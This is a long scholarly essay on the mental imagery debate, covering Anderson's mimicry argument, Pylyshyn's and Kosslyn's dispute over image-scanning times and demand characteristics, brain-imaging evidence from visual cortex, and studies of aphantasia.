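Shepard took the linear response times as evidence of an analog process. Funt's program produces both the linear times and the intermediate orientations using processors that do ordinary digital arithmetic. The processors don't have to be arranged in a sphere, since only the pattern of links between them matters. Linear times and intermediate orientations therefore don't establish that something turns continuously in an underlying medium. The program also weakens the argument that a digital system would have no reason to turn a shape gradually.

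The program does not help the case for propositions, however, because its stored distances are closer to a three-dimensional version of Kosslyn's grid than to a list of statements. If all information about shape must pass from neighbour to neighbour, the wiring enforces the order of the orientations, which makes the medium structure-preserving with respect to rotation. But a supervising processor can also send messages to all the others over a shared line, which it uses to distribute the axis and the number of steps. A different program for the same machine could send information about the shape over this line too, and its running time would not depend on the angle.

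Funt also identifies a gap in the inference that people perform an analog turn because response time rises in a straight line with angle. Before people can rotate one object to match another, they have to find the right axis. If they searched for it, the search time would almost certainly not grow in proportion to the angle, so total response time would not form a straight line. Anyone who explains the line by an analog turn should therefore also explain how people find the axis. Funt's program calculates it from each object's principal moments of inertia, which depend on how the object's mass would be distributed. The calculation takes the same time at every angle, but it does not give a unique answer for some highly symmetrical objects.

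### Objections to the mimicry argument

Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. He also denied that a propositional model deserves as much credibility as an image model just because it can account for the same data. In his view, differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and analog models of imagery seem to differ from their rivals in this way.

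Anderson's theorem requires an invertible function between two theories' representations, and the theories psychologists actually propose may not have one. Suppose one theory records that a lamp is "beside" a chair, while another records the position of each. "Beside" fits a lamp on either side, so the translation is not one-to-one and the theorem does not apply. An experimenter can distinguish the theories by asking people which side the lamp was on. But if people remember the side, the theorist who began with "beside" can add "on the left", and the two theories may become equivalent again. The experiment has then established something about the content of people's memories but has not settled their format.

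The dispute about credibility depends partly on how one regards a propositional model that is adjusted to fit a new result after an image theorist has predicted it. Anderson had anticipated the objection that such a model deserves less credit. He answered that image theorists often had only an intuition about what a picture would do, not a rigorous prediction, and that any rigorous prediction depended on assumptions about process. He accepted that a successful prediction is evidence for the representation-process pair that produced it. A theorist whose model failed to predict the result should normally modify the model, and abandon it only for one that explains the data much more simply.

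This is reasonable for models developed independently, but less so for the mimic in the proof. The formula f∘T∘f⁻¹ contains T, so a theorist who relied on it would always have to wait for the image theorist to work out T first. Anderson allowed that if the simplest propositional process were f∘T∘f⁻¹, that would be grounds for rejecting the propositional process. But he had proved only that a suitable process exists, and in the examples he tried there was always one simpler than f∘T∘f⁻¹.

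Pylyshyn replied in *Validating computational models* (1979). He and Anderson agreed that one should evaluate a representation only together with a process, and Anderson had quoted him on the point. They disagreed about how freely a theorist may choose the process. Pylyshyn held that a good model of the mind has to take the same steps as the mind as well as reach the same answers. He had described several ways to get evidence about the steps, such as looking for signs of intermediate states, comparing how long different problems take, and studying the components of a process separately.

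A mimic is built to pass through matching intermediate states, and with suitable speeds it also takes the right time for each problem. Studying its components separately is a harder test, because people also draw and parse as separate tasks, and Pylyshyn's cognitive architecture requires basic operations to stay the same across tasks. A theorist who accepts this requirement loses much of the freedom that the mimicry depends on.

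Anderson responded to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). His original article already contains an answer to the demand for a fixed architecture. There he granted that behaviour might single out one format if psychologists could justify limits on the processes. But in the imagery debate, he said, such limits were implicit ground rules that changed over time and from one researcher to another. Pylyshyn's architecture would replace them with an explicit rule. Researchers would still have to find out which operations it contains, though, and much of the evidence for that is behavioural.

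### Testing a format together with a process

Anderson's result means that nobody can use behaviour to test a format on its own. But Anderson pointed out that a model with many equivalents can still make a false prediction, and that all its equivalents then fail too. In his view, no existing model of either kind came close to explaining the data on imagery, and building one that did was a more worthwhile goal than choosing between pictures and propositions.

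Funt's program shows how such a test can work. It rotates the whole object once and then compares the two objects once, which is the simple model that Pylyshyn's experiments with good and poor parts ruled out. It also takes the same number of steps for a large object as for a small one of the same shape, because size affects only the stored distances, whereas Shwartz found that people rotate larger images more slowly. The program therefore fails on both points as a complete account of human rotation, and so would a propositional mimic of it.

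Funt could change the program so that it turns the object again after an unsuccessful comparison. That would be a new representation-process pair, and experimenters could test its predictions. They might eventually be fairly confident about the pattern of steps people go through but still not know the format in which those steps take place.

Behaviour also leaves the processing steps somewhat uncertain. Anderson noted that two different transformations can mimic each other if the encoding and decoding around them differ in a compensating way, so psychologists may be unable to test one process without making assumptions about the others. The difficulty also applies to artificial neural networks. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, discuss how researchers infer what a network represents from its performance on a task.

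### Parsimony, efficiency and physiology

Besides behaviour, Anderson considered parsimony, efficiency and physiology as criteria. He thought parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use one format or several, but not what the formats are like.

A single abstract format is more parsimonious because one set of laws would cover memory for both words and pictures. If the two kinds of memory obeyed different laws, a defender of the single format could say that some processes apply only to propositions with visual content, but too many such exceptions would make the theory implausible. Anderson and Paulson found that similar laws of interference applied to verbal descriptions and to faces, and that each kind of material interfered with memory for the other, as one would expect if both were stored in a common format.

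Efficiency favours having several formats, which Anderson acknowledged was the opposite of what parsimony had suggested. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists. A later version, INTERLISP, added arrays, which suit spatial information, and strings, which suit sequences such as text. Lists can hold the same information, but programs that use them for these purposes run much more slowly. Anderson found it compelling that people, too, would have separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information.

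Judgements of a format's efficiency also depend on the process that uses it. Kosslyn and Pomerantz had compared a map with a chart of the distances between cities. They thought the map was better for checking whether three cities lie on a straight line, and the chart better for adding up the length of a flight. Anderson answered that the chart can also be used to check for a straight line, by seeing whether two of the distances add up to the third, as 300 and 400 miles add up to 700. Someone who finds addition difficult could instead measure the flight on the map with a marked string.

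Efficiency could still provide evidence against a single format if people handled one kind of information in a way that would be wasteful under that format. Cooper and Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 points as quickly as polygons with 6, whereas more complex verbal material takes longer to match. To reproduce this difference with one propositional format, a theorist would have to suppose that people can process many propositions at once but don't do so when the propositions are about words, which Anderson called "outrageously inefficient".

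Anderson was not convinced by the polygon result itself, though. The wrong answers that Cooper and Podgorny used for complex polygons had more points out of place than those for simpler ones, so people could have remembered a smaller share of the points and still noticed the difference. He suggested that a fairer test would move the same number of points by the same amount in every polygon.

Physiology is the criterion that could reveal the format itself. Anderson thought that if scientists opened the brain and saw a grid of activity on its surface that matched a picture of the object, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain encoded a grid. He considered such a discovery possible in principle but unlikely. The evidence available in 1978 was much less direct and mostly concerned differences between the two halves of the brain, with the right better at spatial tasks and the left at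 verbal and analytic ones.

These differences are compatible with a single format. The right half of the brain might store propositions about how things look, or it might store procedures for spatial tasks that work on propositions. A 1975 experiment by Patterson and Bradshaw supports the second explanation. People compared faces with one they had memorised. They did better with faces shown to the right half when the comparison was easy, and with faces shown to the left half when it was difficult. They had memorised the faces in the same way for both tasks, so the difference probably came from the operations that each half performs.

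*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* goes further, arguing that evidence such as processing times and verbal reports can help to choose between computational models only if each type of state in a model corresponds to a type of brain state. Someone who thinks that the same computational state could take quite different physical forms on different occasions would then have no basis for preferring one model to another, however much behavioural data they collected.

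## Whether scanning times come from a mechanism or from knowledge of the task

Kosslyn and Pylyshyn both accept that people who scan an imagined map take longer to reach places that are further away. Kosslyn attributes the delay to an inner medium, while Pylyshyn attributes it to what people know about looking at real maps. Other critics suspected that people guess the experimenter wants longer times for longer distances and produce them.

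The results of the original island-map experiment fit all three explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the task, the participants' beliefs or the expectations of the person running the session.

| Change | A medium that attention must always cross | Simulation of what seeing would be like | Compliance with the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task requires a distant place but does not suggest travelling there | Times still rise with distance | Times need not rise | Times rise only if people guess that they should |
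| People learn that the same distance on the map stands for more miles | No change | Longer times, if people imagine the journey | Longer times, if people think that is the point |
| The experimenter expects a different result | No change | No change | Times shift towards the expected result |

The medium in this table is stricter than Kosslyn's, because his program could also "blink" to a new position. Much of the dispute is about when people would choose to do that.

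### Expectations about the result

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Demand Characteristics in Imagery Experiments* explains the worry about compliance with an argument that the psychologist Martin Orne made in 1962. Participants in experiments usually want to help, so they look for clues to the hypothesis and try to produce the predicted result. Wanting to help will not improve anyone's memory for a list of words, but in a scanning experiment only the participant can tell when their attention has "arrived". A helpful person could easily press the button a little later for a place further off.

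In 1980, Mitchell and Richman asked whether people could predict the pattern of scanning times from expectation alone. They told people what a typical scanning experiment varied and what it measured, and asked them to guess how the two were related. People predicted that times would rise with distance. Such a rise is therefore not enough to establish that anyone scanned an image, although it had looked like the most direct evidence for the medium.

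Pinker, Choate and Finke (1984), in *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory*, give two reasons to doubt that expectation explains the real data. Participants in a real experiment are not told which variables matter, and are unlikely to work it out. Also, people who guessed the results misjudged the rate of scanning by a factor of about ten. If crossing 10 cm really adds 0.2 seconds, someone acting on such a guess would add either about 2 seconds or about 0.02 seconds.

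The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a person who is bad at estimating a delay in numbers can still be good at producing a delay of the right length. In *Seeing and Visualizing*, Pylyshyn includes the ability to generate time intervals in proportion to some magnitude among the skills people bring to these tasks.

Richman, Mitchell and Reznick had already reported in 1979 that experimental demand could distort scanning results. FutureLearn, an online course provider, describes a similar experiment. Everyone learned the same map, but some people read that a sandy bay and a telephone mast were 20 miles apart, and others read that they were 80. Response times increased with the stated distance.

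A strict medium cannot explain the 80-mile group's longer scanning times, since the two places were equally far apart on both groups' maps. Kosslyn could reply that the 80-mile group imagined a larger map or scanned it more slowly, and people do take longer to scan larger images. But if a number on a label can change the size or the speed, the medium no longer determines the time. The experiment also can't tell us whether Pylyshyn's explanation is right, since people may have imagined a longer journey, as he proposes, or may have complied with what they took the labels to hint at.

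In 1983, Intons-Peterson studied the experimenters' expectations instead. She gave people a map to scan, a rotation task modelled on Cooper and Shepard's, and a task that Finke and Kurtzman had used to measure the visual angle of mental images. Each task had one version with an imagined stimulus and one with the stimulus in view. She led half of the assistants who ran the sessions to expect better performance with imagined stimuli, and the other half to expect better performance with visible ones. All of them read the instructions from the same script.

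Participants did better in whichever version their assistant expected them to. Videotapes eventually showed that this was because the assistants had unintentionally read the instructions for that version more slowly and clearly.

This weakens comparisons between the speed of imagery and the speed of perception. It matters much less for the scanning effect, which is the difference in times between near and far places within one version. If hurried instructions add 0.2 seconds to every trial, whether the places are 2 cm or 12 cm apart, the slope of time against distance stays the same. In *Is time to scan visual images due to demand characteristics?*, Kosslyn and Jolicoeur (1985) varied experimenters' expectations themselves. They also pointed out that times in Intons-Peterson's scanning task still rose linearly with distance, whatever her assistants expected.

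That rules out only her particular manipulation as the source of the slope. She had given the assistants beliefs about imagery and perception, not about distance, and participants could still have formed their own beliefs about distance. Kosslyn often interviewed participants afterwards and discarded the data of anyone who had guessed the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this only partly solves the problem. A hunch too vague to put into words might still affect someone's timing, and participants who sense that the experimenter hopes they haven't guessed may play down their suspicions.

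### Reaching a place without travelling

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon tried to make the distance effect disappear. They showed people a real map with a light at each landmark and let them operate the lights. Whenever one light came on, another went out at the same moment. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next place lit up. The time between presses was unrelated to the distance between the lights.

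An obvious objection is that nobody had asked the participants to scan. Pylyshyn replies that this is his point, because people can choose to scan an imagined map or to jump from one place on it to another. In a footnote to the later book, he grants that the study only demonstrates the obvious. He is puzzled that so many researchers take scanning times to reveal the nature of the mind, when the times could just reflect people's choice to scan.

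His other experiment required people to use the image to answer a question. They memorised a map, focused on one place, heard the name of a second, and gave the direction of the first from the second as a number on a clock face. From the tree, for example, the tower might be at 2 o'clock. They presumably had to attend to the second place to judge direction from it, but the question did not draw attention to how they moved from one place to the other. The distance between the places again had no effect on response time.

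If people answered from an image, this result rules out a medium that attention must always cross. It is compatible with Kosslyn's theory, which allows jumps, and a defender can add that a format predicts times only when combined with a process. Pylyshyn objects that the process alone then explains the times. If defenders assume that people scan when times rise with distance and jump when they don't, the distances in the image predict nothing. He quotes Kosslyn's 1994 remark that people can control the speed of scanning but cannot eliminate the effect of distance. That would constrain the theory, but Pylyshyn thinks his own data flatly contradict it.

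They may not contradict it, because people can do the clock-face task another way. In 1983, Finke and Pinker asked people whether an arrow pointed at a dot they had seen earlier. Some people learned in advance where the arrow would appear, and they took equally long however far the dot was from the arrow. They seem to have used the warning to work out the direction of every dot from that spot, and then compared the arrow with those directions.

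Pylyshyn's participants also knew one end of the line beforehand. While they waited for the second name, they could have worked out the direction of each of the other places from the first one. When they heard the name, they only had to reverse the matching direction, turning 8 o'clock into 2 o'clock. This preparation would have taken time, so an experimenter could test for it by shortening the wait. If the distance effect came back, that would suggest the times were flat because participants had prepared, rather than because their images lacked distances.

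### Arrows and remembered dots

Finke and Pinker designed the arrow task in 1982 to avoid any instruction to scan. People saw a few dots for several seconds, then a blank field, then an arrow in an unpredictable place. They had to decide as quickly as possible whether the arrow pointed to where a dot had been. Finke and Pinker never mentioned images, scanning or movement to them. Response times still rose linearly with the distance from the arrow to the dot, and people said they had mentally extended the arrow until it reached a dot or an empty part of the field.

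Compliance is an unlikely explanation because the effect appeared or disappeared depending on the length of the warning, and nothing in the instructions indicated that it would.

Pinker and colleagues extended the task in 1984, testing 45 students at nine distances, from 0 to 12 cm, with a delay of 0, 2 or 10 seconds between the dots and the arrow. From 1.5 cm upwards, each extra centimetre added 19.4 milliseconds to the response time. At 0 cm, where the tip of the arrow lay on the dot's former position, people were unusually slow and missed the dot 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent at 3 cm and beyond. A small error in remembering a dot's position matters most when the arrow is right next to the dot, because the dot can then seem to lie well to one side of where the arrow points.

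Another 48 students heard the task described in full and guessed the results. Like Mitchell and Richman's participants, they predicted that times would rise in a straight line with distance, but they did not predict the slow responses at 0 cm. They also expected errors to rise steadily with distance, whereas the actual errors fell steeply at first and then levelled off. If the participants who did the task had been acting out such expectations, they should have been quick and accurate at 0 cm.

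Pylyshyn answers that a separate mechanism, perhaps a crowding of attention, slowed people at the shortest distance, and that tacit knowledge could still explain the times at longer distances. He may be right. He adds that even the experimenters had not foreseen the result. This is a little unfair, because Finke and Pinker had found extra errors at their shortest distance in 1983, and the later experiment included even shorter distances because the group expected people to have trouble with them.

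A bigger difficulty for Pylyshyn is that people had no reason to simulate a delay. The experimenters had told them to answer quickly, and simulating a slow journey would only delay the answer. Nobody had told them to imagine anything either, and he thinks the instruction to imagine prompts the simulation in the map experiment. He can reply that people adopt a strategy that would work on a real display. In these first arrow experiments, they did have a real display in front of them.

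### Images on a visible scene

The arrow and the blank field stayed in view while people judged, so Pylyshyn can treat the remembered dots like an island imagined on a wall. On his account, people use visual indexes, which are mental pointers to things in view, to tie each dot to a real position on the field. They can then use their considerable skill at seeing whether things line up.

Pylyshyn explains a 1978 experiment by Podgorny and Shepard in the same way. They showed people a letter such as F on a grid, or asked them to imagine it there, and timed how quickly they said whether a dot fell on the letter. People were faster when the dot was on the letter than when it was beside it, and faster at a corner than in the middle of a stroke. The pattern was very similar for seen and imagined letters. Pylyshyn suggests that people who imagined an F only had to attend to the rows and columns it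 would have filled. According to Thompson (2011), Pani made a similar proposal about letters visualised in a grid.

Some evidence favours attention over a projected picture. In 1989, Farah found that people became better at detecting spots of light within a letter-shaped region when she told them to attend to it than when she told them to project an image there. A description such as "left column, top row, half of the middle row" would guide attention just as well as an image of the letter, which answers the objection a defender of images could raise, that people need the image to know which cells to attend to.

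People scan mental images faster when their eyes are open and they attend to a scene than when their eyes are closed. *Mental Imagery – Eyes Open and Shut* (2020) attributes the difference to attention moving across the real scene. If this is right, some published scanning rates reflect vision as much as imagery. This account does not explain why scanning time should depend on distance when the eyes are closed.

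Pinker and colleagues also doubted that a visible surface could explain the times. People looking at a surface need not pass through the places in between, because a visual system might store positions as coordinates and calculate with them. Suppose an arrow at (1, 3) points to 2 o'clock and there are dots at (4.5, 5) and (8, 7). The first dot is 3.5 units to the right of the arrow and 2 units up, and the second is 7 to the right and 4 up. Both ratios are 1.75, so both dots lie almost exactly in the direction of 2 o'clock. The division takes no longer for the far dot than for the near one. So an effect of distance on response times reveals something about how people process positions, even when they are looking at a real field.

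To remove the field, the group had 16 students memorise three dots on a card and learn a grid of coordinates. With their eyes closed, the students then heard a direction and two coordinates, such as "2 o'clock, 3, 7", and judged whether an arrow at that place would point at a dot. They took around 6 seconds and missed about a quarter of the arrows that did point at a dot. Times rose with distance across the three longer ranges, but the students were slower at the shortest range, from 2.5 to 5.1 cm, than at the next two.

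The same kind of memory error could explain the exception. Students who redrew the dots at the end of training were off by up to about 0.64 cm. That error shifts a dot by about 9.5° at 3.8 cm, the middle of the shortest range, but by only 5.7° in the next range. The experimenters counted an arrow as pointing at a dot if it was within 10°, so near dots were borderline, and several students said they had re-imagined the arrow or the dots when unsure. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves only three data points to show the rise.

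Pylyshyn notes that these times are much longer than ordinary scanning times. He also argues that extending an imaginary line could not produce the answer, because someone who imagines a line growing only thinks that it is getting longer, and no real line meets a real dot. He suggests that people imagine extending the arrow because that would be the right thing to do with a ruler and a card, but that they reach the judgement by some other means.

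This preserves the tacit knowledge account but makes it more complicated. People would have to do the task in some unknown way and also spend time pretending to extend the arrow, which contributes nothing, although the experimenters had stressed speed. It is simpler to suppose that people do the task by mentally extending the arrow. That doesn't require an inner surface, however. A program could start from the arrow's coordinates, add a small amount in the arrow's direction, check whether any stored dot is close, and repeat. It would take longer to reach a far dot, and its memory could be a plain list of numbers.

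### What happens along the way

The idea that imagined movement is gradual would be more plausible if people could report how far the movement had progressed. Pylyshyn and Jonathan Cohen asked people to imagine an object moving through a region with nothing visible in it, for example in the dark, and to judge where it was at various moments. People judged this poorly, and Pylyshyn concludes that the imagined object does not actually pass through the intermediate positions.

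That is nearly the opposite of what Cooper found for rotation. The two tests are not quite equivalent, because Cooper measured how fast people responded to a shape at the predicted orientation, while Pylyshyn and Cohen asked for a judgement of position. People might pass through positions that they cannot judge accurately. Kosslyn's earlier finding that letters along the route slow people down also suggests that they don't skip everything in between. But some of Pylyshyn's participants said they had not noticed the places between two landmarks unless those places were relevant to the task.

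Researchers had mostly assumed that scanning a map and extending an arrow involve the same process, so that results from the arrow task could be used to answer doubts about the map task. Borst, Kosslyn and Denis tested this assumption in *Different cognitive processes in two image-scanning paradigms* by giving 16 people both tasks with the same arrangement of five coloured dots, turned upside down for one task. Times rose linearly with distance in both tasks, but each centimetre added 81 milliseconds when people scanned from one named dot to another and only 52 when they judged arrows. People who scanned quickly in one task were not reliably quick in the other.

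With only 16 people, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a weaker one could have gone undetected. Borst and colleagues did show that response times within each task were consistent, although a person's slope can be less stable than their times. A second experiment with 16 new people again found no correlation between the two tasks. It also included a version of the arrow task in which every arrow pointed at a dot and people imagined a small spot moving from the arrow to the dot. Slopes in this version correlated with slopes in the map task.

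Borst and colleagues conclude that people mainly transform the image when they scan between named dots, and mainly shift their attention when they judge arrows. Pylyshyn could reply that the two tasks that correlated were the ones in which the experimenters told people to imagine a moving spot, so they may share only each person's idea of how fast such a spot should go. The original arrow task, which lacked that instruction, would then reflect something else. On either interpretation, the arrow results are poor evidence that the original map times did not involve simulation.

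People can sometimes reach a distant place in an image as quickly as a near one, so no medium forces them to cross the distance every time. A wish to please the experimenter cannot explain the arrow task, in which times rise with distance although nobody mentions scanning, and enough advance warning removes the effect. People evidently do sometimes work through positions step by step without being told to, even under pressure to be quick. Kosslyn attributes these steps to a spatial medium, and Pylyshyn attributes them to a strategy borrowed from real seeing. Searching a list of coordinates in small steps would also produce the same times. Scanning times could favour a spatial medium if they increased with distance whatever the task or strategy, but none of these experiments found such an effect.

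## Whether brain evidence decides the format of images

Anderson thought that behaviour could not decide between formats, but he allowed that a picture-like grid of activity in the brain could. In 1982, Tootell and colleagues found something close to this for vision. They trained macaques to stare at the centre of a pattern of flashing lights and injected them with a radioactive sugar that active cells absorb. They killed the animals and examined the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The sugar had collected in the pattern of the lights, a result Pylyshyn describes as a picture "written in the ink of metabolic activity".

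The pattern appears there because the early visual areas form a map of the visual field, with neighbouring places in a scene activating neighbouring patches of cortex. A cell in the primary visual cortex responds on average to a region only about 1° wide, while cells near the top of the visual system can respond to regions of about 30° (Koenig-Robert, Pace and Pearson, 2026, *Spiking the Mind*). The early areas are therefore the obvious place to look for an inner screen. If imagining an object produced a pattern of the right shape there, Kosslyn's visual buffer would have a location in the brain.

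### Activity that moves with the size of the image

Kosslyn and colleagues (1995), in *Topographical representations of mental images in primary visual cortex*, used positron emission tomography (PET), which estimates brain activity from blood flow, to study people as they visualised objects at different sizes with their eyes closed. Primary visual cortex represents the centre of the visual field at the back of the brain and the periphery further forward, so a larger image should produce activity further forward. Activity did peak further forward for larger images, much as it does when people look at larger things.

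The result appeared when the baseline was a task in which people heard the same spoken cues without forming images, but not when the baseline was rest. Kosslyn and colleagues attributed this difference to uncontrolled brain activity during rest. That may be why other laboratories had trouble finding the effect. Pylyshyn counts more imaging studies that found activity only in later visual areas than studies that found it in the mapped areas.

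A scan also cannot show whether the activity contributes to imagery or is only a by-product of it, as heat is a by-product of computing. In 1999, Kosslyn's group reported that magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex impaired imagery, which suggests that imagery depends on the area. Drawing on this result, Kosslyn argues in *Mental Images and the Brain* that if early visual cortex, which supports depictive representations during perception, also plays a functional role in imagery, then imagery does not rely exclusively on the kind of representation that underlies language.

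The argument assumes that the area uses the same format in imagery as in perception. Stimulation cannot confirm this, because disrupting the area would impair imagery whatever format it used. Better evidence would be a case where damage to one part of the map removed the matching part of the image. Farah and colleagues reported something close to this in 1992. Surgeons had removed their patient's occipital lobe, which contains the early visual areas, on one side of her brain. The operation narrowed her visual field, and her mental images narrowed too.

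Pylyshyn points out that the patient had lived with tunnel vision for nearly a year before the imagery tests. When the experimenters asked how near an imagined horse could come before it overflowed her image, she could have worked out the answer from knowing what things now looked like to her. This explanation would be less plausible for a patient tested within days of such an operation, who would have had little time to learn how her view had changed.

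### Whether anything reads the map

In Kosslyn's theory, people see more detail in a large image because it covers more of the medium. Pylyshyn's main objection to the PET result is that the scans did not show a larger image activating a larger area. They showed only that the activity peaks further forward in the brain, which does not explain why a cat's claws are easier to make out in a larger image.

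This is right about what the scans measured, although the peak should also shift if people had drawn a larger image on the cortical map. A greater difficulty is that this map is distorted, with the centre of the visual field taking up far more cortex than an equal area near the edge. Roughly, each doubling of distance from the centre covers the same length of cortex. Moving from 2° to 4° therefore crosses as much tissue as moving from 8° to 16°, although the second distance is four times as long in the visual field. If attention crossed the cortex at a steady speed, both movements would take the same time, yet scanning times increase linearly with distance on the imagined map. Kosslyn's program slides the image instead of moving attention, but on a distorted map the parts of the image would have to slide at different speeds. Either way, the theory needs a process that corrects for the distortion,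 so the layout of the tissue does not by itself explain the linear times.

Even a perfect picture on the cortex would not show that people reason by inspecting it. A picture forms on the retina whenever someone looks at something, but Pylyshyn notes that knowing this has never explained how vision works. Pohl and colleagues (2026) call a neural response "functional" if it makes information about some feature available to other processes, such as those that prepare a movement. The distances on the cortical map would support Kosslyn's view only if they were functional in this sense.

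If every cell in the primary visual cortex were moved to a random position, with all its connections and the timing of its signals unchanged, the picture would be gone. But every cell would still receive and send the same signals, so the person would see, imagine and respond as before. Behaviour therefore depends on which cells are connected. If most connections run between cells that represent neighbouring places, and imagery has to use them, a shift of attention might have to pass through the places in between, much as information in Funt's program has to pass from one processor to the next. The medium would then preserve structure through its wiring. A scan that locates activity does not test this claim, because the claim is about which connections people use when they imagine.

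Michel Denis and Kosslyn wrote in 1999 that nobody was claiming that images have spatial extent or occupy measured portions of the brain. Pylyshyn asks what researchers were then looking for in visual cortex. If images need only a functional space, activity in a mapped area is no better evidence for them than activity anywhere else. One partial answer may be that researchers could look for neural connections that restrict how imagined things move, but the brain-imaging experiments were not designed to do that.

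Cases of brain damage provide further evidence against the view that mental images are pictures on the primary visual cortex. Pylyshyn cites reports of patients blinded by damage to their visual cortex who can still form images. Other patients keep their imagery after losing colour vision or the ability to recognise objects, and some have intact vision but impaired imagery. Some researchers attribute impaired imagery to damage to a process that only generates images, but this cannot explain how imagery survives damage to the visual cortex, where the pictures are supposed to be displayed.

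Pylyshyn concedes that such patients may still have other working parts of the visual system, but says this does not help anyone who thinks images appear on the primary visual cortex, since this kind of blindness always involves damage to visual cortex. A defender could reply that the damage may be incomplete, and that the remaining tissue might support an image even if it cannot support sight. People might also normally use the early areas but manage without them when they have to. That would reconcile the evidence from the patients with the stimulation experiment, but it would mean that a task people normally do with imagery does not require the map.

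Several of Pylyshyn's other objections concern how images behave:

- After staring at a bright shape, people see an afterimage whose apparent size depends on the surface behind it. An afterimage 5° wide looks about 9 cm wide on a wall 1 metre away and about 35 cm wide on a wall 4 metres away. According to Pylyshyn, an image that people imagine on the wall doesn't grow as the wall recedes, as it should if it were a pattern of fixed size on the visual map.
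- People can read a visible grid of nine letters in any order. If they imagine the grid, some orders become very hard, such as the diagonal from bottom left to top right.
- The cortex has no third dimension for depth. Going deeper into the tissue does not lead to cells for more distant places, yet scanning an imagined scene in depth gives results similar to scanning a flat one.

Kosslyn can answer some of these with the processes in his model. Images fade, for example, so the far corner of the grid may be gone before people reach it, and people may adjust an image's size to fit what they want to imagine. Pylyshyn objects that with each such addition, the picture itself explains less.

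Gilden and colleagues (1995) compared imagined and real movement more directly. They had people stare for 150 seconds at a texture drifting across a window on a screen. A dot then moved towards the window and disappeared, and people imagined it continuing and said when it would come out on the other side. The imagined dot seemed to slow down when it moved in the same direction as the texture had, and to speed up when it moved the other way. Koenig-Robert and colleagues count the slowing as evidence that imagined motion engages the brain's motion-detecting cells. Pylyshyn stresses the speeding up, because a real dot would have slowed in both directions. He thinks people picked out fixed places along the path and estimated when the dot would reach each one. The two readings are compatible, since earlier motion could bias those estimates, but imagined motion evidently doesn't just affect those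 cells in the way real motion does.

### Rotation without a reported image

Some people cannot form voluntary images, a condition named aphantasia in 2015. Most have had it all their lives, but a man called M.X. suddenly lost his imagery after an operation to widen the arteries of his heart. Zhao, Della Sala and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Transformation in Mental Rotation Tasks in Aphantasia*, tested him at 71 and compared him with eleven men of similar age, education and intelligence. He scored 32 out of 160, the lowest possible, on a questionnaire about the vividness of images, while the others averaged 139.

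In each of the main task's 960 trials, M.X. saw one of the letters F, L, P and R for half a second, tilted by between 0° and 150°, and had to say whether it was normal or a mirror image. Zhao and colleagues also recorded the electrical activity of his brain. When people mentally rotate something, the voltage over the parietal cortex, at the upper back of the head, usually becomes more negative as the angle grows, starting about 350 milliseconds after it appears. The researchers also gave him a version of Shepard and Metzler's cube task, with a separate comparison group.

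| Figures | M.X.'s accuracy | Others' accuracy | Did M.X.'s times rise with angle? | Did his voltage follow the angle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal letters | 96.3% | 95.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Mirror-image letters | 94.2% | 93.7% | Yes | No |
| Cube figures | 61.3% | 66.1% | Not reliably | Not recorded |

With normal letters, M.X. performed almost the same as the others. Tilting a letter added an average of 136 milliseconds to his response time and 138 to theirs, and the correlation between his times and the angle was 0.96. Mirror-image letters slowed him by only 94 milliseconds when tilted, compared with 197 for the others, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With the cubes, he said he had compared individual cubes and angles by eye.

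M.X.'s response times rose with angle even though he reported no image, so the experience of imagining an object turning cannot be what makes the times rise. Shepard and Metzler's participants did report this experience, which made it natural to take their response times as a measure of it. With the cubes, M.X. was about as accurate as the others, but his times did not rise reliably with angle, so accurate performance does not require that timing pattern.

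The format of whatever he rotated is harder to determine. Zhao and colleagues doubt that it was an image he wasn't aware of, because an unconscious image should still have produced the usual voltage for both kinds of letter. They suggest that he rotated a non-depictive representation, which he could retrieve more easily for familiar letters. But they also note that the voltage is an average over many trials, so it could disappear if he started the rotation at different moments or changed strategy from trial to trial. With one patient and five angles, the missing voltage is not strong evidence about format.

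Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, argues instead that people with aphantasia lack imagery of how objects look but still have spatial imagery. M.X. could then have rotated a spatial image that had no visual appearance. People blind from birth, who also take longer with larger angles, might do the same. If so, images could still have a spatial format, but not necessarily in the visual cortex. Christophel and colleagues (2015) found that early visual areas were active when people retrieved an image from memory, while transforming it was associated with activity in the posterior parietal cortex.

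### Reading imagined content from visual cortex

In early scanning studies, researchers compared the overall activity of whole brain areas, which can change merely because someone is more alert. Researchers now more often use decoding. They train a program on brain activity labelled with what the person was seeing or imagining, then test whether it can identify the content from new activity. They have used activity in various visual areas to distinguish imagined letters, faces, tools and scenes.

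Successful decoding shows that an area carries information about the imagined thing, which is the weakest sense of "represent" that Baker and colleagues distinguish. It does not show what format the information is in, since a program could also learn to tell apart two six-digit numerals that stood for an apple and a carrot. Decoding is more informative when a program trained only on seen objects can identify imagined ones, because seeing and imagining must then share some of their code.

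Pylyshyn replied to evidence of this kind that vision and imagery might share a vocabulary of symbols for visual properties. However, Koenig-Robert and colleagues cite work by Naselaris and colleagues (2015), who could tell which of many paintings a person was imagining from activity in early visual cortex, using the line orientations that different parts of it prefer. If the shared vocabulary consists of edges at particular places in the visual field, it is quite close to a depiction.

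Decoding also works in some people who report no mental images (aphantasia). Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, identified imagined content from early visual cortex about equally well in people with and without aphantasia. But the code was different in those with aphantasia, and a program trained on their brain activity during seeing could not identify what they tried to imagine. The signal was also on the same side of the brain as the imagined pattern, whereas each half of the visual field normally maps onto the opposite half of the brain.

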